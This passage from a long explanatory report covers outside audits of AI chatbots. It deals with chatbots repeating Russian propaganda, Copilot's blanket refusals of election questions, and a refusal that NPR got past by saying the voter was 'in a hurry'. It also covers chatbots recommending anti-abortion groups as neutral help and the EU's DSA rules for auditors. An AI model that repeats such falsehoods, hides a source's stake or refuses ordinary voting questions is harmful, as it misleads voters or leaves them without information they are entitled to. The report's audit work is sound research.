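| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Non-response | 31% | 0% |
| Refuted the claim (the remainder) | 51% | 65% |
| Fail rate as defined in July 2025 | 49% | 35% |
| False claims as a share of answers other than non-responses | 26% | 35% |

The chatbots had improved by the July definition. They repeated falsehoods more often and also refuted them more often, so whether they improved overall depends on how much harm a refusal does.

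The choice of claims also affects the fail rate. The rate fell from 40 percent in June 2025 to 25 percent in July, probably more because the claims changed than because the chatbots improved, since NewsGuard tests claims that are spreading at the time. In August it used only ten claims, Euronews reported, so each one accounted for a tenth of the result.

### Thirteen questions, each asked 32 times

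In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 on April 22, 2025. They entered 13 prompts by hand in the ordinary web interfaces, running four instances of each chatbot from Manchester and four from Bern. Two members of the team had worked on *Stochastic lies*, which also used several instances of each chatbot. The test produced 32 answers per prompt (4 chatbots × 2 cities × 4 instances), or 416 in total. Every prompt asked for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources with links.

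The researchers adapted five prompts from NewsGuard's report. Three others concerned claims that major news media had widely debunked, such as that NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. The last five matched detailed claims that appeared only in Pravda's stories, such as that the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

Twenty-one answers (5 percent) supported the false claim, and 14 of these came from Gemini. Gemini was also the least consistent. Two instances of it differed on 17 percent of the prompts on average, compared with 3 to 4 percent for the other chatbots. Thirty-four answers (8 percent) cited a Pravda site, but only four used it to support a false claim. Ten presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives it more credit than it deserves.

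The citations depended heavily on the type of prompt:

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from NewsGuard | 5 | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
| Niche claims found only in Pravda's stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |
| Widely debunked claims | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| All | 13 | 416 | 34 (8.2%) |

The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of prompts, just as the error rates in *Gender Shades* depended on the mix of faces. If the prompts had covered ten widely debunked claims, two of NewsGuard's claims and one niche claim, it would have been (2 × 8.75 + 12.5) / 13, or about 2.3 percent. Without any widely debunked claims, it would have been 10.6 percent. Neither mix is more correct than the researchers' own, because nobody outside the companies knows how often people ask each kind of question.

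The choice of chatbots could have changed the total even more. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 Pravda citations, Grok-2 produced the other six, and ChatGPT and Gemini produced none. An audit of Copilot alone would have reported 27 percent, or 50 percent using only the niche prompts.

### Why one team found 33 percent and the other 5

Alyukov and colleagues phrased all 13 of their prompts as neutral questions. For example, they asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", whereas NewsGuard had asked why he banned it, a question with a false premise. False premises can greatly reduce a chatbot's accuracy, as they did in the news quiz by Suzgun and colleagues.

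Wording alone could in principle explain the whole gap. If NewsGuard's innocent prompts had also produced false answers 5 percent of the time, or about 8 times out of 150, the leading and malign prompts would have needed a rate of 143 out of 300, or 48 percent, to bring the total to 151. That is plausible, but one of NewsGuard's published examples suggests that the rate for its innocent prompts was higher than 5 percent. Four of the ten chatbots said yes to the neutral question "Did fighters of the Azov battalion burn an effigy of Trump?" At a 5 percent rate, the innocent prompts for the other 14 claims would have produced only about four false answers in total.

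Other differences probably contributed. Alyukov and colleagues did not test several of NewsGuard's chatbots, including those from Inflection and Perplexity. They also collected the chatbots' answers almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report, which debunked some of the claims. NewsGuard warns that replications often give different results because chatbots start citing new debunks as they appear.

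NewsGuard also used a broader definition of misinformation. It counted answers that repeated a claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. Adding their ten "conflicting reports" answers to the 21 false ones would raise the rate only to 7.5 percent, although some answers that did not cite Pravda may also have been ambiguous.

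Alyukov and colleagues criticized NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts or its coding scheme, for relying on obscure prompts designed to evade safeguards, and for counting chatbots as having repeated claims that they had flagged as disinformation. The complaint about missing prompts is justified and the most serious, because outsiders cannot rerun an audit without them. The complaint about evading safeguards applies at most to the malign prompts, a third of the total. Under NewsGuard's published rules, an answer that classified a claim as misinformation counted as a debunk, so the complaint about flagged claims holds only for answers with a weaker caveat.

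The two studies found that chatbots cited Pravda at similar rates. NewsGuard found links to the network's false stories in 56 of 450 answers, or 12 percent, compared with 8 percent in the academics' test. At least 95 of the 151 false answers NewsGuard recorded therefore had no such link. A chatbot could have found the claims in those answers elsewhere, since Pravda only republishes what other outlets and influencers have already said.

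### Planted propaganda or missing information?

NewsGuard inferred from the Pravda network's high output and small readership that it was trying to influence AI models. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, had estimated that Pravda published 3.6 million articles a year, but one of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The nonprofit called the suspected tactic "LLM grooming". A developer might collect the articles as training data, so that the model learns the false claims, or a chatbot might find the articles when it searches the web.

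NewsGuard's evidence mainly concerns web search. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated February 20, 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its report. The chatbot almost certainly found the article by searching, because developers take much longer than two weeks to train and release a model. NewsGuard wrote that 3.6 million articles of propaganda were now "incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI systems, but its audit found links to only 92. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* raised the possibility that Pravda propaganda might enter training data through Wikipedia, since Wikipedia articles cited Pravda sites and developers often train models on Wikipedia. It did not show that any model had learned a false claim that way.

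Alyukov and colleagues tested whether data voids could explain the citations instead. Researchers first used the term "data void" for search queries that return little reliable material, so that poor sources dominate the results. The team reasoned that chatbots would cite Pravda in response to all kinds of prompts if seeding had succeeded, but mainly on topics that reputable media had not covered if data voids were the cause. The 34 citations fit the data void explanation, since none appeared in response to prompts about the widely debunked claims.

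This evidence is weaker than the number of answers suggests. Copilot cited Pravda in all eight of its runs for each of three prompts, so repeating a prompt added little information. In effect, the researchers found that five of the 13 prompts led to citations and that none of the five was among the three widely debunked claims. If chance alone had determined which five prompts these were, it would have missed those three with a probability of

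C(10, 5) / C(13, 5) = 252 / 1,287 ≈ 0.20

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The researchers reported a statistically significant effect of prompt type, but their regression treated the 416 answers as separate observations. They had also chosen the niche claims because only Pravda had published them, so a chatbot that searched for those claims was always likely to find Pravda.

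Better evidence comes from two of their prompts that differ in only one word. No chatbot cited Pravda when asked whether US laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine, a claim that many news organizations have debunked, but Copilot cited it every time it was asked the same question about Armenia. A much more detailed question about CIA laboratories in Ukraine also led no chatbot to cite Pravda, which suggests that the coverage of a topic matters more than how specific the question is.

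Even so, the test cannot rule out seeding. Propagandists can succeed by being the only ones to write about an obscure topic, without outranking major news organizations on well-covered ones. Alyukov and colleagues answered that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on niche topics, whereas Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material of every kind. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill some voids without trying to. The two explanations are therefore compatible, and Sadeghi (2025) combined them in *AI and Data Voids*, three months after co-writing NewsGuard's report.

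Counting citations also cannot detect false claims that a model learned in training, because the model could repeat them without citing anything. Gemini gave two-thirds of the false answers and never cited Pravda. It might have learned the claims in training, found them on other websites or made them up. The researchers thought it unlikely that the chatbots had made up the claims, because several supported false claims in response to the same prompts and none made up links. The researchers neither required nor blocked web searches. Running the same prompts with search switched off would have helped to separate what the models had learned in training from what they found online.

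The remedy depends on why chatbots repeat propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites NewsGuard's result as a reason for removing Pravda sites from a new model's training data, but that would not stop a chatbot from finding them through web search. Where reliable sources are scarce, Alyukov and colleagues recommend supporting journalism and research to fill the gaps and having search engines display warnings. They also warn against exaggerating the threat, partly because Kremlin campaigns overstate their own influence to justify their budgets.

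### Biased questions and state media

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organization that studies extremism and disinformation, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek on five topics related to the war in Ukraine (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). For each topic, the researchers wrote a neutral question, a biased one that assumed a pro-Russian view, and a malicious one that demanded evidence for such a view. They asked each question in five languages and published separate results for each type, with 100 answers per type and 300 in total.

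The chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11 percent of answers to neutral questions, 18 percent for biased questions and 24 percent for malicious ones. These sources included state media such as RT, official channels and sites with covert links to the state. ChatGPT cited almost three times as many of these sources for malicious questions as for neutral ones, while Grok cited about the same number for each type.

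However, the questions differed in subject as well as wording. The neutral question about refugees asked how European states supported them, while the malicious one asked for sources on refugees plotting terrorist attacks. The second subject might lead to more Russian sources however the question is worded. A cleaner test would have asked about the same claim neutrally and then with a false premise.

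The results are also a poor measure of accuracy, since a chatbot can cite a state outlet for a true statement or to rebut it. ISD considered the citations a problem in themselves because the EU has sanctioned many of these outlets. ChatGPT cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reposted in answers to questions in Italian, Spanish and German. A filter that blocked only RT's own web address would have missed the repost. Gemini cited the fewest Russian sources, but it refused some of the biased and malicious prompts and did not always provide links.

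Only two links in the test led to Pravda sites. This fits the data-void explanation, because ISD asked about broad, heavily covered topics. However, ISD said it had too little data to judge whether large-scale grooming was taking place.

### Chatbots against search engines

None of these audits shows whether people would do better without a chatbot. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with the search engines that people might use instead. They wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false narratives that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, and NPR entered them in Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex.

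An answer counted as a debunk only if it corrected the claim or false premise at the start, analyzed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these was a complete failure, and anything in between was "muddled". The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. For example, all six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had shelled.

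An answer labelled "muddled" can be more misleading than the label suggests. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The chatbot said only in its sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation.

To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only the cases in which nothing challenged the false narrative. A page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. This rule favors search engines, because one good link is enough to pass even if the user never opens it, yet the chatbots still failed less often. But the leading questions may have put the search engines at a disadvantage. People often search with a few keywords instead of a full question, and a false premise in the query can bring up pages that share it.

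The AI summaries above the search results did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives. Microsoft's appeared for fewer than half of the questions and, when they did appear, failed to debunk most of the narratives. After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. As with Bing Chat in 2023, a fix for the auditor's own prompts does not show that the system will handle similar prompts correctly.

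Google objected that such questions are rare in ordinary use. This is a good reason not to treat the failure rate as the share of everyday answers that are false, but the products can still be compared because they were asked the same questions. The test is much better evidence about current chatbots than the audits of early 2025, because companies have since replaced the models those audits tested. It does not show how much chatbots have improved since then, because it left out malign prompts and used different claims. The test was only in English. A separate NewsGuard audit that did include malign prompts found that chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods 24 percent of the time in English and 33 percent in Mandarin.

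### Before and after a fact check

If data voids cause false answers, publishing reliable information should make those answers less common. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Full Fact came closer to testing the effect of publication directly. From February 2026, its reporters asked several models a neutral question about a claim just before publishing a fact check, then asked again afterward. Many of the claims concerned fake or mislabeled images, including some from the war with Iran, and not all of the claims were state propaganda.

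Grok and one Gemini model later corrected their errors about a fake image of burning ambulances and an invented confrontation in Parliament, citing Full Fact's articles. Two Gemini models continued to describe an AI-generated image of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission. Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

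The citations are good evidence that the fact checks helped in those cases, but they do not show how large the effect was. Some answers would have changed anyway from run to run, and other news outlets may have debunked the same claims. Asking each question several times before and after publication would have shown how much the answers varied by chance. Delaying some fact checks at random would have provided a control group, but a fact-checking charity might reasonably refuse.

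Full Fact reported 39 major errors in five months but not how many answers it had collected, so nobody can calculate an error rate. Each of the 39 entries in its list can cover up to four models that made mistakes about the same claim, so there were more than 39 wrong answers.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact's use of the API did not reflect the usual ChatGPT experience. It also objected that the prompts linked to social media posts instead of including the images. A model that could not open the link would have had to guess what the picture showed. Google said that Full Fact had used outdated models, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the claims when the company retested them. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when many of the fact checks were already online. Its result is relevant to what Gemini's users see now, but it doesn't show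 what they would have seen while the claims were first spreading.

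## Election audits and the law on outside scrutiny, 2024 to 2026

In spring 2024, researchers working with the Dutch television program *Nieuwsuur* asked Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT to plan campaigns for the European Parliament election, including ways to discourage people from voting. They found that Copilot could produce propaganda, and Microsoft promised better safeguards. In May, Microsoft apparently added a software layer that stopped Copilot from answering many questions about elections. Such a layer prevents some false answers but also blocks questions about how to register to vote.

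In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) measured how often the three chatbots refused questions about that election and the 2024 US presidential election. Four of the seven researchers worked for AI Forensics, which had helped audit Bing Chat in 2023.

### Telling a refusal from an answer

The researchers counted a refusal when a standard message replaced the answer, such as "Looks like I can't respond to this topic." They call this active moderation, because a program separate from the model intervenes. They did not study passive moderation, in which a company retrains the model so that it tends to answer differently. ChatGPT sometimes replied that it had no information about an election's results, which they treated as a lack of data rather than moderation. Excluding these replies makes sense for studying company policy, but it understates how often voters got no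 information.

In the largest test, software entered 100 prompts into Copilot's web page twice in each of ten languages, for a total of 2,000 queries. Half the prompts were about the EU election and half about the US election. Some were matched pairs that differed only in a phrase such as "EU election" or "US election", just as the résumé experiment changed only the name. A smaller test swapped election keywords within ten prompts in five languages.

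| Share of prompts Copilot refused | EU election | US election |
|---|---|---|
| Language with the most refusals | 93% (English) | 96% (English) |
| Language with the fewest refusals | 23% (Greek) | 20% (German) |
| Dutch, 20 matched prompts | 25% | 45% |
| Keyword test, all five languages | 72% | 91% |
| Keyword test, Dutch | 39% | 74% |

The gaps between languages are far too large to be due to chance. The Dutch gap between the two elections is less certain because it rests on only 20 prompts, but the keyword test shows a gap in the same direction. If the gap is real, Copilot was more likely to answer a Dutch voter about an election they could vote in than about a foreign one, though getting an answer was not necessarily good for the voter.

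The researchers tested Gemini and ChatGPT by hand with 20 prompts in five languages. Gemini answered only 2 percent of them. ChatGPT rarely refused, and some of its answers were wrong. For example, it said that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory, although Belgium does.

### When a refusal does more harm than an answer

Stanusch and colleagues prefer strict, consistent moderation to ChatGPT's approach, and they say Copilot's moderation works better in English than in German or Dutch. But they did not measure the accuracy of Copilot's answers, so their figures cannot show which voters were better off.

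Suppose that one in five of Copilot's answers about the EU election was wrong in every language. Of 100 questions in English, it would have refused 93, answered about 6 correctly and got 1 wrong. Of 100 questions in Greek, it would have refused 23, answered 62 correctly and got 15 wrong. Refusing is the better policy only if

e × (harm of a wrong answer) > harm of a refusal

where e is the error rate of the answers the chatbot would otherwise give. At one in five, a wrong answer has to do more than five times as much harm as a refusal. That is plausible for a question about the date of the election, but much less so for one about which parties are running.

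The harm of a refusal also depends on what the chatbot offers instead. If it links to the election office, the voter only has to click. But in a 2026 test by the States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit, ChatGPT and Google's AI sent US voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

A chatbot may also refuse a question once and then answer it. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes a test that NPR ran before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Posing as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter, NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. All five declined at first, so an audit that stopped after the first answer would have recorded a refusal rate of 100 percent. NPR got past most of the refusals by adding that the voter was "in a hurry". Within two or three prompts, every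 chatbot except Gemini had given lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, but none gave a list to the independent.

Refusal rates can also change without notice. Three months after their first tests, Stanusch and colleagues manually asked Copilot 50 questions about the EU election again. Its refusal rate had fallen from 90 to 30 percent in English and from 80 to 28 percent in Polish. The rates now differed less between languages, as the researchers had recommended, but only because Copilot refused less in all of them. They found the change by chance and could not determine why it had happened or whether Microsoft had made it deliberately.

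### What the Digital Services Act requires

An EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), gives regulators and some researchers ways to ask. It places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has formally designated. Four articles matter most for audits:

| Article | What the company must do | Who examines the service |
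|---|---|---|
| 34 | Assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, including risks to elections, fundamental rights and public health | The company |
| 35 | Take reasonable and effective measures against those risks | The company |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit at least once a year | An audit firm the company hires |
| 40 | Give data to regulators and to approved researchers who study systemic risks in the EU | Regulators and outside researchers |

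EU lawmakers wrote the Digital Services Act for services that host or find other people's content, and adopted it shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At first, the act applied to chatbots only through older products. The Commission designated Bing as a search engine in April 2023, and Stanusch and colleagues argue that the act covers Copilot because Microsoft built it into Bing. It is less clear whether the act covers Gemini, which has its own web address. Google describes Gemini as part of its services, however, and the act also covers systems "related" to a designated one.

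On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) describe in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. It was the first generative AI service to be designated, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. The company has until January 2027 to comply, after which the Commission can fine it up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

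| Product | Position under the act in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Designated search engine, with duties from January 2027 |
| Copilot in Bing | Part of Bing, a designated search engine |
| Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode | Part of Google Search, a designated search engine |
| Grok within X | Part of X, a designated platform |
| Gemini | Unclear |
| Claude and Perplexity | No designation |

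It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission designated ChatGPT because it responds to users' questions, including by searching the web, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) argues that the designation covers the part of the product that retrieves web pages but not its conversational part. On that reading, the risk rules would cover a wrong election date that ChatGPT found on a web page, but might not cover the same date if it came from the model's training data. Users and auditors often can't tell which source the date came from. The legal scholar Tobias Mast considers the designation defensible but expects its effect to depend on how the Commission applies it, according to *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (2026).

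The EU's AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2024, does not give outside researchers a right to data like the one in Article 40 of the DSA. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. But under Recital 118, if a model is built into a service designated under the DSA and the service follows the DSA's risk rules, regulators should presume that the model meets the AI Act's corresponding duties, unless a significant risk appears that the DSA's rules do not cover. The AI Act may matter more for a product such as Claude, because it covers the model even though the chatbot is not designated under the DSA. The Act also classes systems intended to influence voting as high-risk, but ordinary chatbots are not marketed for that purpose.

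### The auditor a company hires

An Article 37 audit is a compliance audit. The company chooses and pays a firm and gives it access to company records. The firm then gives a positive or negative opinion on whether the company has met its legal duties. The act bars the firm from accepting a fee that depends on the result and from auditing the same company for more than ten years in a row. Those rules reduce the risk of collusion that Mökander and colleagues saw in internal audits, but a firm that hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

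The two kinds of audit also test different things. A company could assess election risks carefully, adopt reasonable measures and receive a positive opinion from its hired auditor while its chatbot still gave some voters the wrong registration deadline. An outside auditor would find the wrong deadline but could not tell whether the company knew about it. When Copilot's refusal rate fell, Stanusch and colleagues could only record the change, whereas a hired auditor could have asked Microsoft about the decision behind it. The Commission asked Microsoft about the election risks of Bing's AI features in March and May 2024, but the answers are not public.

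Article 40 could give outside researchers some of the data a hired auditor sees. Researchers apply through the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base, which for OpenAI is Ireland. They could ask how often ChatGPT refused election questions in each language and compare the answer with their own tests. The article also covers data that anyone can see on a service, which helps people who study public posts on a social network, but most chatbot conversations are private. Article 40 still goes further than the US court rulings that made it legally safer to test a website, because those rulings gave auditors no right to the company's data.

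None of this has happened yet for ChatGPT, and the first compliance audit may not be public before 2028. Others have proposed that the company should not choose its own auditor. The Tech Policy Press article *Chatbot voting advice could help and harm voters. Let’s regulate accordingly* suggests that a politically independent agency could oversee audits of voting advice, but notes that countries such as Canada have no suitable agency.

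### Seven products before the US midterms

The US midterms prompted the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) to commission a much larger outside audit from Dewey Square Group, a public affairs firm. Gardner (2026), IFPG's founder, announced the second set of results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. By late October the firm had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode.

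The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions. This is a better guide to what voters want to know than a list that experts make up, though people may phrase things differently to a chatbot. In a sample from October, the researchers found:

| Measure | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Voting questions: outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| Voting questions: could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
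| All questions: at least one clear factual error | 5.1% |
| All questions: a clear error or a misleading claim | 10.9% |

An answer could mislead a voter if it might cause them to miss a deadline, go to the polls on the wrong day or skip a required step. For example, Claude gave voter registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones.

Gardner reports that Claude gave faulty answers to about a third of the voting questions, Copilot to a quarter and ChatGPT to a tenth. If all seven products gave the same number of answers, Claude and Copilot gave about 60 percent of the faulty ones, and about 8 percent of the other five products' answers were faulty. The overall average of 13.9 percent therefore describes none of the products well. Gemini's results similarly distorted the average in the broadcasters' study.

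IFPG's announcement does not give the detailed scoring rules or the number of voting answers in the October sample. The total of 151,872 covers every kind of question since the audit began, so it cannot be used in place of that number. The sample size matters most for the rates of individual products. With 1,000 voting answers in total, or about 143 per product, the margin of error for Claude's rate would be about 8 percentage points. With 200 in total, it would be about 17 points, and it would be impossible to tell Claude and Copilot apart.

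Language also affected refusals here, but in the opposite direction from Copilot in 2024. The researchers asked four of the questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. The products refused, returned an error message or gave no answer 32 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English. Only 15 percent of the Spanish answers' citations to official sources led to a page in Spanish.

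The researchers also asked about opponents' attacks on Democratic candidates, but not about attacks on Republicans. In the answers, the share of citations to reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18 to 4 percent, while the share to local news rose to 31 percent and the share to partisan outlets also rose. The audit therefore cannot show whether the products treated the two parties alike.

### How far the companies' objections succeed

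Anthropic, whose product did worst, objected that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar, Bot Mutiny reports.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because a model can behave differently through the API and in the browser. Before the German state elections of 2024, AlgorithmWatch found that Gemini gave inaccurate answers through the API 45 to 60 percent of the time, while the browser version blocked nearly all election questions. IFPG's comparison is the right kind of reply, but to settle the matter IFPG would need to report the number of paired questions and the error rate for each route, not just that the answers were "comparable". Until then, the one-in-three figure is decent evidence about Claude through the API but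 weaker evidence about the chatbot.

API results can still matter to voters. When a 2024 test found that Meta's Llama 2 had described a nonexistent service for voting by text message in California, Meta replied that Llama 2 was a model for developers. But the public could use it through chatbots such as Perplexity Labs and Poe (Los Angeles Times, *AI doesn’t have all the answers*, 2024). Safeguards that exist only in a company's own app do not protect people who use its model elsewhere.

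OpenAI objected that the experiment had set out to elicit a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. This seems to refer to NPR's test with the hurried voters, and it is partly right. NPR showed that ordinary pressure can get past a refusal, but not how often people apply it. The objection is weak against IFPG, which used common searches and did not push for an answer.

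Anthropic also reported that users asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01 percent of its US conversations during one week of September. Outsiders cannot check this figure, and it excludes questions about deadlines and polling places, the topics on which IFPG found the errors. Anthropic said it had since updated Claude's default instructions on voting advice. Microsoft did not dispute Copilot's error rate and said it had improved the chatbot's election answers.

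### Grading errors by their consequences

IFPG's two figures for voting questions show why a single error rate is a poor guide to harm. Fewer than half of the outdated or inaccurate answers could have misled a voter in a way that mattered. If an error of type k occurs in a share pₖ of answers and does harm hₖ, the expected harm per answer is

H = Σ pₖ × hₖ

Take two invented chatbots that each get 14 answers in 100 wrong:

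| Per 100 answers | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors, such as an old office address for a candidate | 12 | 4 |
| Errors that could cost someone their vote | 2 | 10 |
| Total errors | 14 | 14 |
| Harm, if a serious error counts ten times as much | 32 | 104 |

The weight of ten is a matter of judgment. If an auditor publishes the number of errors at each level, and not just a single score, readers who disagree with that weight can apply their own.

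Grading by type of fault is easier but less informative. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 29 percent of answers to general questions in English were flawed. Sixteen percent were incomplete or unclear, 6 percent outdated and 6 percent inaccurate. ISD reported that the outdated and inaccurate answers, 12 percent in total, could meaningfully mislead a voter. But an incomplete answer can be as harmful as a false one if it leaves out an identification rule, and an outdated answer may be harmless if the rule hasn't changed much. IFPG's definition, which is based on what the voter might do next, handles both cases better.

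Coders need a rule for judging how serious a wrong answer is, because the same error may be serious on one day and trivial on another. If a chatbot gives a registration deadline that is a week too late, a voter who relies on it can lose the chance to vote. A date that is a week too early usually does no harm, unless it has already passed and the voter gives up.

Broad criteria raise the failure rate that an audit reports. In a study by the company Forum AI, chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90 percent of the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Only about 36 percent of the answers contained a factual error. Someone who saw only the first figure might conclude that chatbots almost never get the facts right.

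Auditors have good reason to keep publishing minor errors alongside serious ones. AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024), from the team that tested Llama 2, warns that hundreds of small mistakes could make voting seem so complicated that people give up. The team did not show that this happens, and it would be hard to detect by grading answers one at a time.

### Sources that hide an interest

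Audits of what chatbots tell pregnant users have found that an answer can also mislead without a factual error, by presenting an advocacy group as a neutral source of help. Jessica Valenti's *Our Anti-Abortion, AI Dystopia* describes a 2026 test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by the news site openDemocracy in Britain, Germany and Italy. All four gave women information from at least one group that campaigns against abortion, and presented such groups as legitimate sources. Some answers recommended ProFemina, which Valenti describes as an affiliate of Heartbeat International, a large network of centers that try to dissuade people from having abortions. The watchdog group Campaign for Accountability (2025) had found AI products in the United States referring users to a hotline that Heartbeat runs.

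This is misrepresentation of a source, even if every sentence about pregnancy is true. A woman who knows that a counseling center opposes abortion can take that into account, and one who takes it for a clinic cannot. Checking the medical facts alone would miss the problem. An auditor has to record which organizations an answer recommends, look up their stated aims and then calculate

nondisclosure rate = (referrals to groups with a stake that the answer does not mention) / (all referrals to groups with a stake)

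The same rule should apply to abortion providers and abortion rights groups. Otherwise the audit measures only whether chatbots cite organizations that the auditor dislikes.

Every chatbot recommended such a group at least once, but that doesn't show how often they do so. A chatbot that did so in only 2 percent of its answers would have an 87 percent chance of doing so at least once in 100 independent answers (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

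In the EU, the most relevant duty is probably Article 34 of the DSA, which requires designated services to assess risks to public health, to people's physical and mental well-being and to fundamental rights. Article 35 would then require a service to act against a serious risk, for example by labelling groups that campaign on the issue. The act's advertising rules would help only if the group had paid to appear in the answer. Article 34 does not make a company liable for every bad referral. A regulator would need evidence of a pattern across many users, which could come from a larger audit but not from a handful of journalists' prompts. From January 2027 the duty will apply to ChatGPT's answers in Germany and Italy, but it will not apply to the same referral from Claude unless the Commission designates Claude too.

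## Auditing personalized answers and agents, 2026

Chatbot auditors usually remove the user's history. *Stochastic lies* opened a new chat for every question, and Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats so that one test conversation could not influence the next. In a search engine audit, Hannák and colleagues found no measurable effect of search history in their artificial accounts, but chatbots now store far more about their users. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested how this stored information affects answers about the US midterm elections.

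### What a clean account leaves out

ChatGPT's memory began as a list of saved notes. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that automatically selects memories from past chats. When it announced a newer version in *Dreaming*, OpenAI wrote that memory lets conversations "start from shared context rather than from scratch." An account with no history therefore behaves like a first-time user's.

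*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) analyzed 2,050 memories, the notes ChatGPT saves about its users, from 80 accounts and found that the system had created 96 percent of them without a request. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* examined data donated by more than 1,200 users. The 766 donors with at least one memory had 12,112 in total, or about 16 each. More than a third of the donors had none, so a clean account may represent them better than one with memories. However, ChatGPT can also draw on past chats that it never saved as memories.

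Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, showed how far answers in real accounts can differ from those of a model without user history. They had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste 13 prompts into their own accounts, and sent the same prompts to the same models through the API. When the prompt asked for five companies to recommend, Tesla appeared in 93 percent of the API answers but only 35 percent of the users' answers. Memory may explain only part of that gap, because other parts of the product, including its hidden instructions, could also have affected the users' answers. Isolating the effect of memory would have required the same users to repeat the prompts with memory off.

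An auditor can instead state the user's identity in the prompt. Fortune (2025) describes a study of the 2024 US election in which statements such as "I am a Democrat" swayed models' answers to varying degrees. But a chatbot with memory may have only hints about someone's politics, scattered over months of conversations about other things. In April 2026, Columbia Journalism Review reported that no study had directly tested how personalization affects the news and news sources that chatbots present.

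### Asking 160 people's own accounts

For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton University recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, five states with competitive Senate races. As in the crowdsourced audits that Sandvig and colleagues proposed, participants followed instructions, but they used their real accounts. Each participant installed a browser extension that sent a set of questions to ChatGPT between October 31 and November 3, 2026, and recorded the answers. It sent every question four times and switched memory off for two of them.

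Some questions asked where the Senate candidates stood on an issue, and others concerned the Trump administration, local news about the election or how to vote. One asked which Texas Senate candidate to choose if the user's main concern was the cost of living. Participants told the researchers which party they supported, but the researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT.

Two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favors the Democratic side) to +3 (favors the Republican side). They received all four answers to a question together, in random order, with no indication of which ones had used memory.

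### Separating memory from chance

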